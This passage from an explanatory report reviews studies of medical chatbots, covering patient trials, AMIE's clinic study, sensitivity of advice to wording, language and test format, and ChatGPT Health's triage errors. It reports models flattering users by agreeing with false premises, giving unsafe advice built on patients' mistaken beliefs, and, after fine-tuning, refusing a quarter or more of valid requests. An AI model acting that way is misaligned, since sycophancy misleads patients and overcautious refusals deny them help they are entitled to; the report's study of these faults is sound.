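In the headache scenario, where the cause was a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), two participants sent GPT-4o similar messages. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent replies.

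The two messages differed in a clinically important way, however. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the pain had come on suddenly, which is an important sign of a bleed. A model should treat that message as more urgent. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because the symptoms both users reported can also indicate meningitis, which the doctors had listed as a relevant condition. GPT-4o could have asked how quickly the pain began.

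The pair also can't show whether the difference between the messages caused the difference in advice, because GPT-4o's output is partly random and each user received only one reply to that message. Suppose the team had sent each message 100 times. If one had produced emergency advice 95 times and the other 20 times, the content or wording of the messages would be the likely cause. If both had produced it about 60 times, the different advice would have been due to chance. Controlled tests of rewording allow this comparison because they keep the medical facts constant and repeat each version.

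### Exams and simulated users did not predict the results

Developers could not have foreseen these results from the usual tests. Bean and colleagues gave the three models 236 licensing-exam questions from MedQA about the medical conditions in the ten scenarios. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while participants using that model scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

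The team then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played the patient in 300 conversations with the same three models, using instructions adapted from CRAFT-MD. These simulated users chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human results. They also behaved much more uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right disposition or none did.

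The simulated users' scores barely indicated which scenarios were hardest for people. Had they done so, the simulation could have been useful despite being too easy. When simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, human users scored only about 2 to 3 points higher in choosing a disposition. For naming conditions, simulated and human scores showed no relationship. Each estimate rests on only ten scenarios and is imprecise, but none supports using simulated users in place of people.

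Research outside medicine suggests why simulated users do better. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in customer-service tasks. The simulated customers volunteered all relevant information at the start, stayed polite, and cooperated when the AI system made mistakes. The system succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with simulated customers, compared with 63.6% with real people.

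Medical simulations can have accurate content but unrealistic conversation. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared patients played by LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with patients played by trained people. The clinical content was similar, but the LLMs differed in conversational style and tended to express more negative emotion. Trained people are an imperfect standard, because they know which facts their role contains.

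Simulation is still useful for finding faults early. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India using simulated users based on real conversations. The tests found unsafe behaviour, which was corrected by adding rules to the prompt and changing how the system routed messages. The paper warns that real conversations are longer and more varied, so the chatbots still need live monitoring after release. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers developers a way to compare simulated dialogues with real ones before relying on the simulation.

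### AMIE with patient actors

In Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), the chatbot decides what to ask, which reverses the roles of the Oxford trial. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version trained partly on simulated consultations, with automated feedback on the chatbot's side of the dialogue. This differs from training that rewards only the correct answer to a complete case.

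One study compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians in 159 scenarios. Trained actors played the patients and communicated by text chat, without knowing whether they were talking to AMIE or a physician. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialist physicians rated it higher on 30 of 32 criteria. The primary care physicians were not used to consulting by text chat, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

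AMIE seems to have gathered information about as well as the physicians and interpreted it better. When Tu and colleagues had AMIE diagnose the same cases from the physicians' conversations, it was about as accurate as it was from its own, and it outperformed the physicians in both conditions. Matching physicians at questioning is still a good result for an LLM, given how poorly general models have done in simulated interviews. In a separate test with fully simulated patients, however, AMIE's accuracy fell when the patient had low English literacy.

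### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The first test with real patients took place at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used a newer version of AMIE, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro without additional medical training. Instead, the software around the model divided the conversation into five phases and kept a running summary of the patient, along with lists of possible diagnoses and missing information.

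1. In the intake phase, AMIE asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. During history taking, it chooses questions according to the possible diagnoses and the gaps in its information.
3. It then tries to distinguish between the remaining diagnoses, summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it.
4. It presents possible diagnoses as topics to discuss with the doctor.
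5. It answers further questions and checks that the patient has understood.

The third phase addresses the first loss in the Oxford trial, because a patient who sees a summary can notice an error or omission before AMIE gives its assessment. The fifth phase addresses the second loss, although the study did not test what patients understood.

Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched each conversation live and had to stop it if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, the conversation seriously distressed the patient, the advice could cause clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the same physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The patient's own doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

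Of the 114 patients who started the conversation, 100 completed it, and 98 of those also attended the appointment. Two of the other 14 had to leave the study because their conversations turned out to concern pregnancy or mental health, which the study excluded. Both patients wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on record.

The supervising physicians stopped none of the 100 conversations. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a small risk. If 3% of conversations needed to be stopped, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in a sample of 100.

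The March preprint by Brodeur and colleagues describes three occasions when physicians did intervene in lesser ways. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming. The first two interventions are relevant to weak dialogue because the physicians thought the patients still needed to be asked a question or given safety advice.

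The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October, and reports of that version give a higher count, with corrections or additions in up to six conversations. Live Well News also mentions one made-up statement. *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) calls the additions frequent, but six out of 98 is about 6%. That rate is low for a supervised system, but it would be a serious concern for an unsupervised service with millions of users if the missing remarks were about emergencies.

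Physicians who reviewed the transcripts rated most of AMIE's history-taking favourably. They found the past medical history inadequate in two cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. These ratings are the study's closest measure of how well AMIE sought information. A reviewer can notice that AMIE never asked about medicines, but would not know about a relevant symptom that the patient never mentioned.

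### How accurate were AMIE's diagnoses?

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output determined a final diagnosis from the patient's records. That diagnosis, or one very close to it, was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 88 of 98 cases (90%), among the first three in 73 (75%) and first in 55 (56%).

The reference diagnoses were not fully independent of AMIE. The patients' own doctors could see its list of possible diagnoses before the visit, and those who read it may have been more likely to settle on a diagnosis it suggested. In 52 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these cases than in the 46 confirmed by a test, although the difference was not significant. Its accuracy was still high in the confirmed cases, so the doctors' access to the list is unlikely to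 explain the whole result.

Blinded reviewers rated the diagnoses of AMIE and the doctors as similar in quality, and their management plans as similarly safe and appropriate. The doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors could examine the patient, consult the records and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. The comparison therefore doesn't show which would do better with the same information.

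An exploratory analysis tracked AMIE's list of diagnoses after each turn. In conversations that ended with the right diagnosis, the list was more accurate after the first turn than in unsuccessful conversations, and it improved as the conversation went on. In the unsuccessful conversations, extra turns did not improve the list. AMIE's confidence rose in both groups, which is a problem for any system that relies on the model's confidence to determine when to end the questioning.

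### Why the two results differ

| | Oxford trial | Boston clinic study |
|---|---|---|
| Who led the conversation | The participant | The chatbot, in five phases |
| People | UK adults playing a role | Patients with their own complaints |
| Models | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Emergencies | Included | Excluded |
| Live supervision | None | A physician watched every chat |
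| Control group | Yes | No |
| Main accuracy measure | What the participant concluded | What the chatbot listed |

The headline figure of under 34.5% is the share of Oxford participants who named a relevant condition, whereas the 90% is the share of cases in which AMIE itself did. The closer Oxford equivalent is the 66% to 73% of conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition. AMIE could also list many more conditions than the Oxford chatbots, which suggested about two on average. AMIE's first three suggestions contained the final diagnosis 75% of the time, which is not far from the Oxford figures.

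This comparison is rough, and in one respect it puts AMIE at a disadvantage, because AMIE had to match a single diagnosis while the Oxford scoring accepted any condition on the doctors' list. But it shows that the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The larger loss in the Oxford study occurred between the chatbot's reply and the user's conclusion, and the Boston study did not measure that step. The Boston patients already had an appointment, so they didn't have to decide where to seek care.

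Patient selection also favoured good results in the clinic study. Staff had already ruled out emergencies, so AMIE never had to send a patient to hospital. Participants needed English as their primary language and a laptop or desktop computer, since the study did not allow phones. They were younger than the clinic's urgent-care patients overall, more than half of whom were over 60. The supervisors noted that older patients often needed longer conversations because they typed slowly and had long medication lists or complicated histories. Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them more careful.

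Role-play affected the Oxford results in ways that are hard to predict. A participant reading about a headache doesn't feel the pain and has less reason to keep asking questions. But the written scenario also described the symptoms clearly, which real patients must do for themselves. Because the control group had the same scenarios, role-play alone can't easily explain why chatbot users did worse than people using a search engine.

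Brodeur and colleagues also used a newer model that reasons before it answers, and switched midway to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because of delays. The better result in Boston could come from the newer model, the structured interview, the easier selection of patients or a combination of these. A trial could isolate the effect of the structured interview by giving similar patients the same model, half with a structured interview and half with an open chat.

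The lack of a control group limits other claims as well. Google announced the *Lancet* publication under the title *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). This claim rests largely on surveys and on interviews in which doctors described patients as better prepared. In 33 of the 44 surveys completed by doctors who had read AMIE's material, the doctors called it helpful for preparing. The study can't show that relationships improved, because it had no comparable visits without AMIE beforehand.

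### How patients use chatbots outside trials

The Oxford task resembles a common real use of chatbots. In a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, which *CARE-Bench* cites, 41% of US adults who used chatbots for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. No doctor has yet ruled out an emergency for these users, and no supervisor is reading the replies, so the Oxford trial is the better guide to their situation, despite its older models.

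Many patients also return to a chatbot over weeks. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients to keep diaries of their chatbot use for four weeks and then interviewed them. The patients sought emotional support as well as help with decisions, appointments and medical language. The sample is too small to show how common each use is, and the study did not set out to measure medical accuracy. But it suggests that trials of single conversations miss part of how patients ordinarily use chatbots. A patient who returns after an appointment may supply a fact that was missing the first time or carry forward an early mistake.

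### Would newer models or better-informed users help?

Neither study tested a model that is current in December 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users would do better. The models already scored 94.9% on naming conditions when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge alone could hardly have improved that part of the task. It could have improved dispositions, where the models averaged only 56.3%. Newer models may also ask better questions and give clearer replies, but only a test with people can show whether users then make better decisions.

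Some later work has returned to simulation. In August 2026, Google presented a version of AMIE that conducts live video consultations. Google had tested it in simulated settings (Palepu, 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*). Video could give a chatbot information that a patient doesn't think to type, but simulated consultations can't show how well this works with someone who is ill at home.

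Flashman (2026), writing for the charity Patient Safety Learning in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, argues that people need to learn how to use commercial AI tools for their health. Training might discourage closed questions and encourage fuller first messages. It is less likely to help a patient who doesn't know that the speed of a headache's onset matters, so the application still has to ask about it.

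## Prompt dependence: the same facts in different words

Prompt dependence is a change in an application's output caused by differences in the wording, detail or format of the input. Such changes are sometimes desirable. A patient who adds that a headache peaked within seconds has supplied a new fact and should get more urgent advice. A change in advice is a fault when the medical facts are the same. The two messages about a brain haemorrhage in the Oxford trial are not evidence of this fault, because one of them contained an extra fact.

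### The equivalence requirement

Let x and x′ be two messages, and let D(x) be the disposition an application recommends in reply to x. If x and x′ are clinically equivalent, meaning that they state the same medical facts, then:

D(x) = D(x′)

The requirement applies only to the disposition. An application may answer a frightened patient more gently than a calm one, provided it recommends the same level of care to both. The flip rate is the share of equivalent pairs that break the requirement:

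flip rate = pairs with D(x) ≠ D(x′) ÷ all equivalent pairs tested

A fair test includes some pairs of prompts in which a medical fact changes, as well as pairs that differ only in wording. An application that tells everybody to see a doctor has a flip rate of zero, but it also gives the same advice when the facts should change it.

Chance also causes flips. Suppose a model recommends emergency care in 60% of its replies to either version of a message. The wording has no effect, but one reply to each version would still disagree 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). Researchers therefore need to run each version several times and compare flips between versions with flips between repeated runs of the same version. If the probability of emergency advice is p for one wording and q for the other, then:

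flip rate between versions = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

average flip rate within versions = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

difference = (p − q)²

Rewording can have a large effect but raise the flip rate only slightly, because the rise equals the square of the change in probability. If rewording lowers the probability of emergency advice from 60% to 40%, two answers differ 48% of the time when the wording is the same and 52% of the time when it changes.

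Tests of prompt wording need to compare individual answers as well as total scores, because a model can change many of its answers and keep the same accuracy. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) tested small medical models on 91 exam questions with two nearly identical sets of instructions, at temperature zero. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scored 35% with both sets but chose the same option on only 64% of the questions. The models scored not far above the 20% expected from guessing, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

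### Which changes carry medical information?

The definition is simple, but it is often hard to decide whether two messages are equivalent.

| Change to the message | Does it carry medical information? | What the application should do |
|---|---|---|
| A typing error | No, unless it alters a number or a drug name | Give the same advice, or check the doubtful word |
| An anxious tone | Usually not | Recommend the same care, perhaps with more reassurance |
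| The patient's sex | Depends on the complaint | Change the advice only where sex affects the risk |
| "Three days" becomes "a while" | Yes, because a fact has been lost | Ask how long |
| "My friend says it is nothing" | No, unless the friend has relevant knowledge | Give the same advice |
| The question assumes something false | It reveals a belief, not a symptom | Recommend the same care and correct the belief |
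| The same question in another language | Not about the body, but it may hint at the country | Keep the same urgency, and ask about the country if local guidance matters |

Changes in tone can be hard to classify because they may also change the clinical facts. "Really bad" pain may be worse than "bad" pain, and "I think it came on suddenly" is weaker evidence of sudden onset than "it came on suddenly". Whether the patient's sex matters depends on the complaint. It is rarely relevant to a splinter, but lower abdominal pain in a woman can be a sign of ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb.

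### Why wording changes the advice

An LLM's reply depends on every word in the prompt; the model does not first extract the medical facts and then apply a fixed rule to them. A message worded the way people write about minor complaints may therefore make replies suited to minor complaints more likely, even when the symptoms are serious. When two dispositions are about equally likely, a small shift in their probabilities is enough to change the advice.

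Training is a second cause, because developers tune models on human ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. This can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites research that found sycophancy in five commercial assistants, and describes how it might affect an anxious patient. Someone who asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV may get a soothing list of unlikely possibilities, when they need to hear that the fear is unfounded.

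A model can also agree with a user because of a narrow idea of helpfulness. If a patient asks why one drug is safer than another, the most direct answer is a list of reasons, which presupposes that the drug is safer. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* similarly argues that a model appears more helpful when it assumes the user is right.

### Tone, typing errors and sex

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, measured how treatment advice responds to changes that are meant to have no medical content. They used more than 200 cases, some from cancer care and some from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, where patients put questions to doctors. They altered each case in nine ways:

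- swapping or removing the patient's sex
- adding hedges such as "maybe", or exclamations and emphatic words such as "wow" and "really"
- turning full stops into exclamation marks
- inserting typing errors or stray spaces
- converting the text to capitals or to lower case

Four models (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med) answered each version three times. The team then compared the changes in advice with those between repeated runs of the original message, as the equivalence test requires. After every kind of alteration, advice on whether to manage the problem at home changed 5 to 13 percentage points more often than between repeated runs. For advice on whether to see a clinician, the increase was about 1 to 5 points. Emphatic language had the largest effect on both.

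Emphatic language is also the change least clearly equivalent to the original wording, since it may indicate how severe the symptoms are. Typing errors and stray spaces are better evidence because they are rarely related to an illness, and they raised the rate of changed self-care advice by 7 and 6 percentage points, respectively. But in the paper's appendix, the version of a woman's case that should have omitted her sex lists her as male, and the version with stray spaces has the word "male" inserted twice. Some of the measured effect may come from such mistakes. The same kind of mistake could also have contributed to the finding that the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men when the text had stray spaces.

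A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), added physicians for comparison. Ten physicians judged original and reworded cases, and none saw two versions of the same case. The reference answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original case. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the reference answer 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. Emphatic wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

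Rewording may have accidentally changed the medical meaning, so the team repeated the analysis using only cases in which most physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions.

| Who judged the case | Change in accuracy after rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

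The physicians' decisions in this table are stable partly because the team chose cases where they were. The models' losses are more informative, since they occurred where physicians saw no reason to change the recommendation. However, Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no decision does not prove that two messages are equivalent. Their filter for sex-specific cases could also miss some. It removed cases containing words such as "pregnant" or "ovary", but a case of lower abdominal pain might contain none of them.

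MedGemma changed least, but it was also the least accurate on the original cases, at 74.2%, which limits the value of its stability.

The two studies differ on whether rewording leads models to recommend more or less care. The 2025 study emphasised models that wrongly told patients to stay at home, whereas the follow-up found that most models recommended too much care and often did so more after rewording. The earlier study's measure of reduced care counted only shifts towards less care, so it could not show the overall direction. Together, the studies are evidence that wording affects advice, but not that it makes models consistently more or less cautious. All the models in both studies are old by the standards of December 2026, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current products.

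### Positive and negative questions

A patient who hopes a treatment works may ask "Does it work?", while a sceptical one may ask "Does it not work?" In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reach the same conclusion from the same evidence when the wording of the question changes. They wrote 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments and put them to eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both questions in a pair came with the same summaries of clinical trials, so differences between the answers could not come from the model finding different documents.

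Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer by which way it said the evidence pointed. Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for answers to a positive and a negative question. Most of the disagreement between framings would therefore have occurred without any change in wording. Without the repeated runs, all of it would have looked like an effect of framing.

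The remaining 4-point gap is statistically clear, and the underlying effect may be larger than it looks. By the formula for flips, the gap corresponds to a shift of about 20 points in the probability of a given conclusion, if the shift is the same for every question. This estimate is rough because Yun and colleagues repeated the positive questions but not the negative ones.

Some of the prompt pairs are not equivalent, because a request for studies showing that a treatment is good calls for different studies than a request for studies showing that it is harmful. But this difference can't explain the whole effect, which was largest for "How effective is it?" and "How ineffective is it?", two ways of asking for the same information.

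The gap grew to an average of 7.7 points in longer conversations. The simulated user first asked about a treatment, then mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, and finally thanked the model for recommending the treatment, whether or not the model had recommended it. A patient who returns to a subject with growing conviction may therefore get less reliable answers than one who asks once.

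The researchers found no difference in framing effects between plain and technical questions, though they had expected plain language to make the effects worse. The models had the right documents in both cases. An ordinary application that searches for its own sources might retrieve worse ones for a plain question.

### Questions built on a false belief

When a prompt contains a false belief, the application has to do more than ignore the wording. It has to detect the mistake, correct it and avoid advice that only makes sense if the belief is true.

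*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with drugs that have two names. Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen (paracetamol), so a request to explain why one is safer than the other makes no sense. The team wrote such requests for 50 drugs whose names the models could match almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied every time, and Llama 3 8B complied 94% of the time. Llama 3 70B refused the most requests, 21 of the 50. Lack of knowledge can't explain these results, because the models could match the names but did not use that information when a request implied that the two drugs were different.

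These requests are artificial, and the models are several generations old. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used real questions and newer models. They collected 1,103 questions from r/AskDocs to which a clinician had responded by correcting an assumption instead of answering as asked. In one example, modelled on such posts, a 67-year-old woman on insulin has a red toe and asks how to take out a splinter. She assumes that she can treat the toe at home, but a possible infection in a diabetic foot needs urgent examination.

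The team tested five models on 100 of the questions and scored whether each reply corrected a false assumption and whether it still gave the advice that the assumption called for.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Still gave advice based on it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 74% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 74% |

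The best models usually pointed out the problem and then answered the question anyway. In the splinter example, GPT-5 warned the patient not to remove the splinter if the toe was red, and then explained how to approach removing it. The second measure counts any description of splinter removal as a failure, even if the reply also sends the patient to hospital. This is strict, but a patient who wants instructions could easily miss a short correction. Physicians examined ten of GPT-5's replies that contained a correction, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

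When a patient repeats someone else's opinion, it can affect a model's answer as a false belief would. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) added outside opinions to medical exam questions and found that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when the opinion was stated assertively. Whether a patient writes "my friend says it is nothing" or "my friend wonders if it is nothing" should not affect the diagnosis, because the difference reflects the friend's manner.

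### The same question in another language

A medical question translated from English into German might properly get a different answer, even though the facts are the same, because medical guidance varies between countries. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of osteoporosis. US guidelines estimate fracture risk with a tool that uses about ten variables, while those in German-speaking countries use one with more than 50.

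Experts disagree on whether models should adapt their answers to the language of the question. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Anthropologists favoured adapting answers, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. The equivalence requirement partly resolves this disagreement, because it applies to how urgently a patient needs care. A Spanish speaker with a sudden, severe headache needs an ambulance whether they are in Madrid or Buenos Aires. Because Spanish is spoken in both places, the language alone is a poor guide to which country's guidelines apply.

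In the most careful recent test, the language of the question affected the details of chatbots' antibiotic advice but not the basic decision about whether to prescribe. For *Guideline Concordance of Antibiotic Recommendations From Large Language Models in Dentistry*, Alkhanishvili, Gogilashvili and colleagues (2026) gave 20 dental cases to the free versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in September 2026, three times each in English and in Georgian. All 360 replies were right about whether the patient needed an antibiotic, so that decision never changed between languages or runs. But in the first run, 95% of the English replies fully followed the reference guidelines, compared with 77% of the Georgian ones. When an antibiotic was needed, the chatbots named an accepted first choice in all 30 English replies but in only 21 of the 30 Georgian ones.

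The team compared the replies mainly with Scottish guidance because it could find no Georgian guideline. A different drug in a Georgian reply may therefore reflect different prescribing habits rather than an error. However, most of the drugs had a broader spectrum than the guidance accepts, which encourages antibiotic resistance. The questions also came from a dentist who described each case fully. Patients would write less precisely, so the result may not hold for them.

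Other comparisons give mixed results. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, 13.8% of Arabic replies to questions about diabetes contained harmful or contradictory advice, compared with 8.0% of English ones, but the effect of language on safety ratings was not statistically significant. For ChatGPT, the difference was in the opposite direction. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* compared Polish with English and also found that the effect depended strongly on the model. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models rated the same description of depression as more severe in English than in Chinese and were more likely to recommend a therapist. The difference in recommendations is harder to defend as local adaptation, because it affects whether a person is told to seek help at all.

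### Remedies on the developer's side

Developers can add instructions to the hidden part of the prompt. In the drug-name test, when Chen and colleagues told the models that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the drug's names first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the illogical requests and gave the right reason. But the reminder pointed to the fact that exposed the mistake, and a developer can't know in advance which fact each patient will have wrong.

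Broader instructions helped less. When Sambara and colleagues told models to identify false assumptions before answering, the share of replies that still gave advice based on those assumptions fell from 80% to 56% for Qwen, but only from 60% to 55% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 73% to 72% for GPT-5. Detecting the errors is only part of the problem, since GPT-5 still gave such advice in 60% of cases and Claude in 33% even when the team supplied a list of the false assumptions.

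A model that questions patients' assumptions more often can also wrongly correct patients who are right, which *MedRedFlag* did not test for. Outside medicine, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that systems checking a question's assumptions can do worse on ordinary questions, because they reject assumptions they can't prove. Most patients' questions probably contain no dangerous mistake, so a small rate of false corrections could affect many people.

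Another approach is to rewrite each message in a standard form before the model answers it, which should remove typing errors, capitals and emotional language. But rewriting can also change the facts. When Alkhanishvili's team had its dental cases professionally translated, "severe" became "acute" in three of them, and only a translation back into English revealed it. "Acute" describes how quickly a condition develops, not how bad it is. Yun and colleagues simplified "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" to "treatment after surgery", which could mean many other things. An automatic rewriter would make such changes across millions of messages without anyone checking them.

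Some indirect evidence suggests that tidying the text is not enough. In the 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues, the non-medical changes lowered diagnostic accuracy by an average of 7.6 points in conversations and 7.2 points when GPT-4 had condensed the conversation into a summary. The study was not designed to test rewriting as a remedy, and its summariser had instructions to change as little as possible.

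Asking patients to confirm a summary, as AMIE did in the Boston clinic study, would catch some of these errors, such as "severe" being changed to "acute". The study did not measure how much this step helped, and patients would not notice a missing fact unless they already knew it mattered.

Developers could address the fault more directly through training, by showing a model several versions of each message and penalising it whenever its disposition changes. The training would also need near-identical messages in which one fact does change, or the model might learn to ignore small differences that matter, such as the word "suddenly". The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained two models on 300 illogical drug requests. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on similar requests about cancer drugs, which were not in the training set, rose from 12% to 100%. After training, however,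 it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with only 12. Refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious fault in a product for patients, although Chen and colleagues describe the result as a successful balance.

### Can patients learn to ask better questions?

Much popular advice puts the responsibility on the user. The Korea Daily's *AI Health Advice* (2026) attributes the failures in the Oxford trial to how people talked to the models and reports that some users reached 94.9% accuracy by talking to them differently. No group of users reached that accuracy; the models did when working alone from the complete written scenarios.

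The article's main tip, not to open with the name of a disease, is sensible and fits the evidence on leading questions. It would help a patient who writes "Could this be a brain haemorrhage?", but no rule about phrasing can supply a fact that the patient doesn't know is important. For example, even a perfectly phrased question about the splinter would be the wrong question for the woman with the red toe to ask.

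More detailed guidance has the same problem. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* advises users of GPT-4o to hedge outside opinions and to provide a complete history, examination findings and test results. Patients could learn to hedge, but at home they usually have no examination findings and may not know what a complete history includes. The advice also comes from experiments on exam questions, not from a trial in which people learned to follow it.

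Such a trial would be fairly simple. Researchers could give one group a short lesson and another group none, let both consult the same chatbot, and compare the dispositions they chose. A third group could use a chatbot that asks for the missing facts, which would show whether teaching patients achieves as much as improving the application.

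## Dependence on the test format: the dispute over ChatGPT Health and emergencies

Like patients, researchers can change a model's advice through their wording. How they put a test question and what form they require the answer to take can both change the error rate they report. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported in February that OpenAI's new health product under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, then gave the same emergencies to general models and got under-triage rates between 17% and 50%, depending on the format.

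### The original test

Ramaswamy's team, at Mount Sinai in New York, tested ChatGPT Health through its website on 9–11 January 2026, days after its launch. Clinicians had written 30 scenarios from 21 clinical domains, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs or laboratory results. The team ran each of the 60 versions in 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether care was hard to reach. This produced 960 responses, each in a new conversation.

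Three physicians used published guidelines to set the right level of care. They chose a single level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest. The main results come from the vignettes with a single right answer:

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Too little care | Too much care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
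| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The excess care in the first row was mostly mild. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), ChatGPT Health sent none of the non-urgent patients to an emergency room but told many to take steps such as booking an appointment. It recommended such steps in 95% of responses when it had no measurements and in 34% when it had them.

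Every prompt set strict rules for the answer. ChatGPT Health had to rely only on the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one letter from A to D and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose even if it would normally have asked a clarifying question. These rules make answers easy to score, but they prevent the model from asking for more information or giving conditional advice. Its stated confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and it did not predict which answers to the same vignette were right.

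### Two conditions behind the 52%

The emergency figure is 33 of 64 responses. The 64 responses come from four vignettes in 16 variants each, and the vignettes cover only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis.

| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with laboratory results | 5 of 16 |
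| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 88% of the asthma responses and 16% of the ketoacidosis responses, so the combined rate of 52% is far from the rate for either condition. The 16 variants of each vignette also describe nearly the same case. A reviewer for *Nature Medicine*, which published the study, objected that the team had not really tested the product 960 times. In the published review file, Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed that these were not 960 independent scenarios.

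Later in January, the team tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 responses. Adding these to the first 64 responses would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. Neither the original rate nor this one estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general, because the team did not sample the emergencies that people bring to a chatbot.

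The individual failures are still worrying. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and one version of the case included a raised carbon dioxide level, a sign that breathing may be about to fail. ChatGPT Health took the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In several ketoacidosis responses, it named the condition correctly but advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told OPB (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026) that the bot struggled with complicated cases in which time mattered.

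### Reassuring relatives and crisis messages

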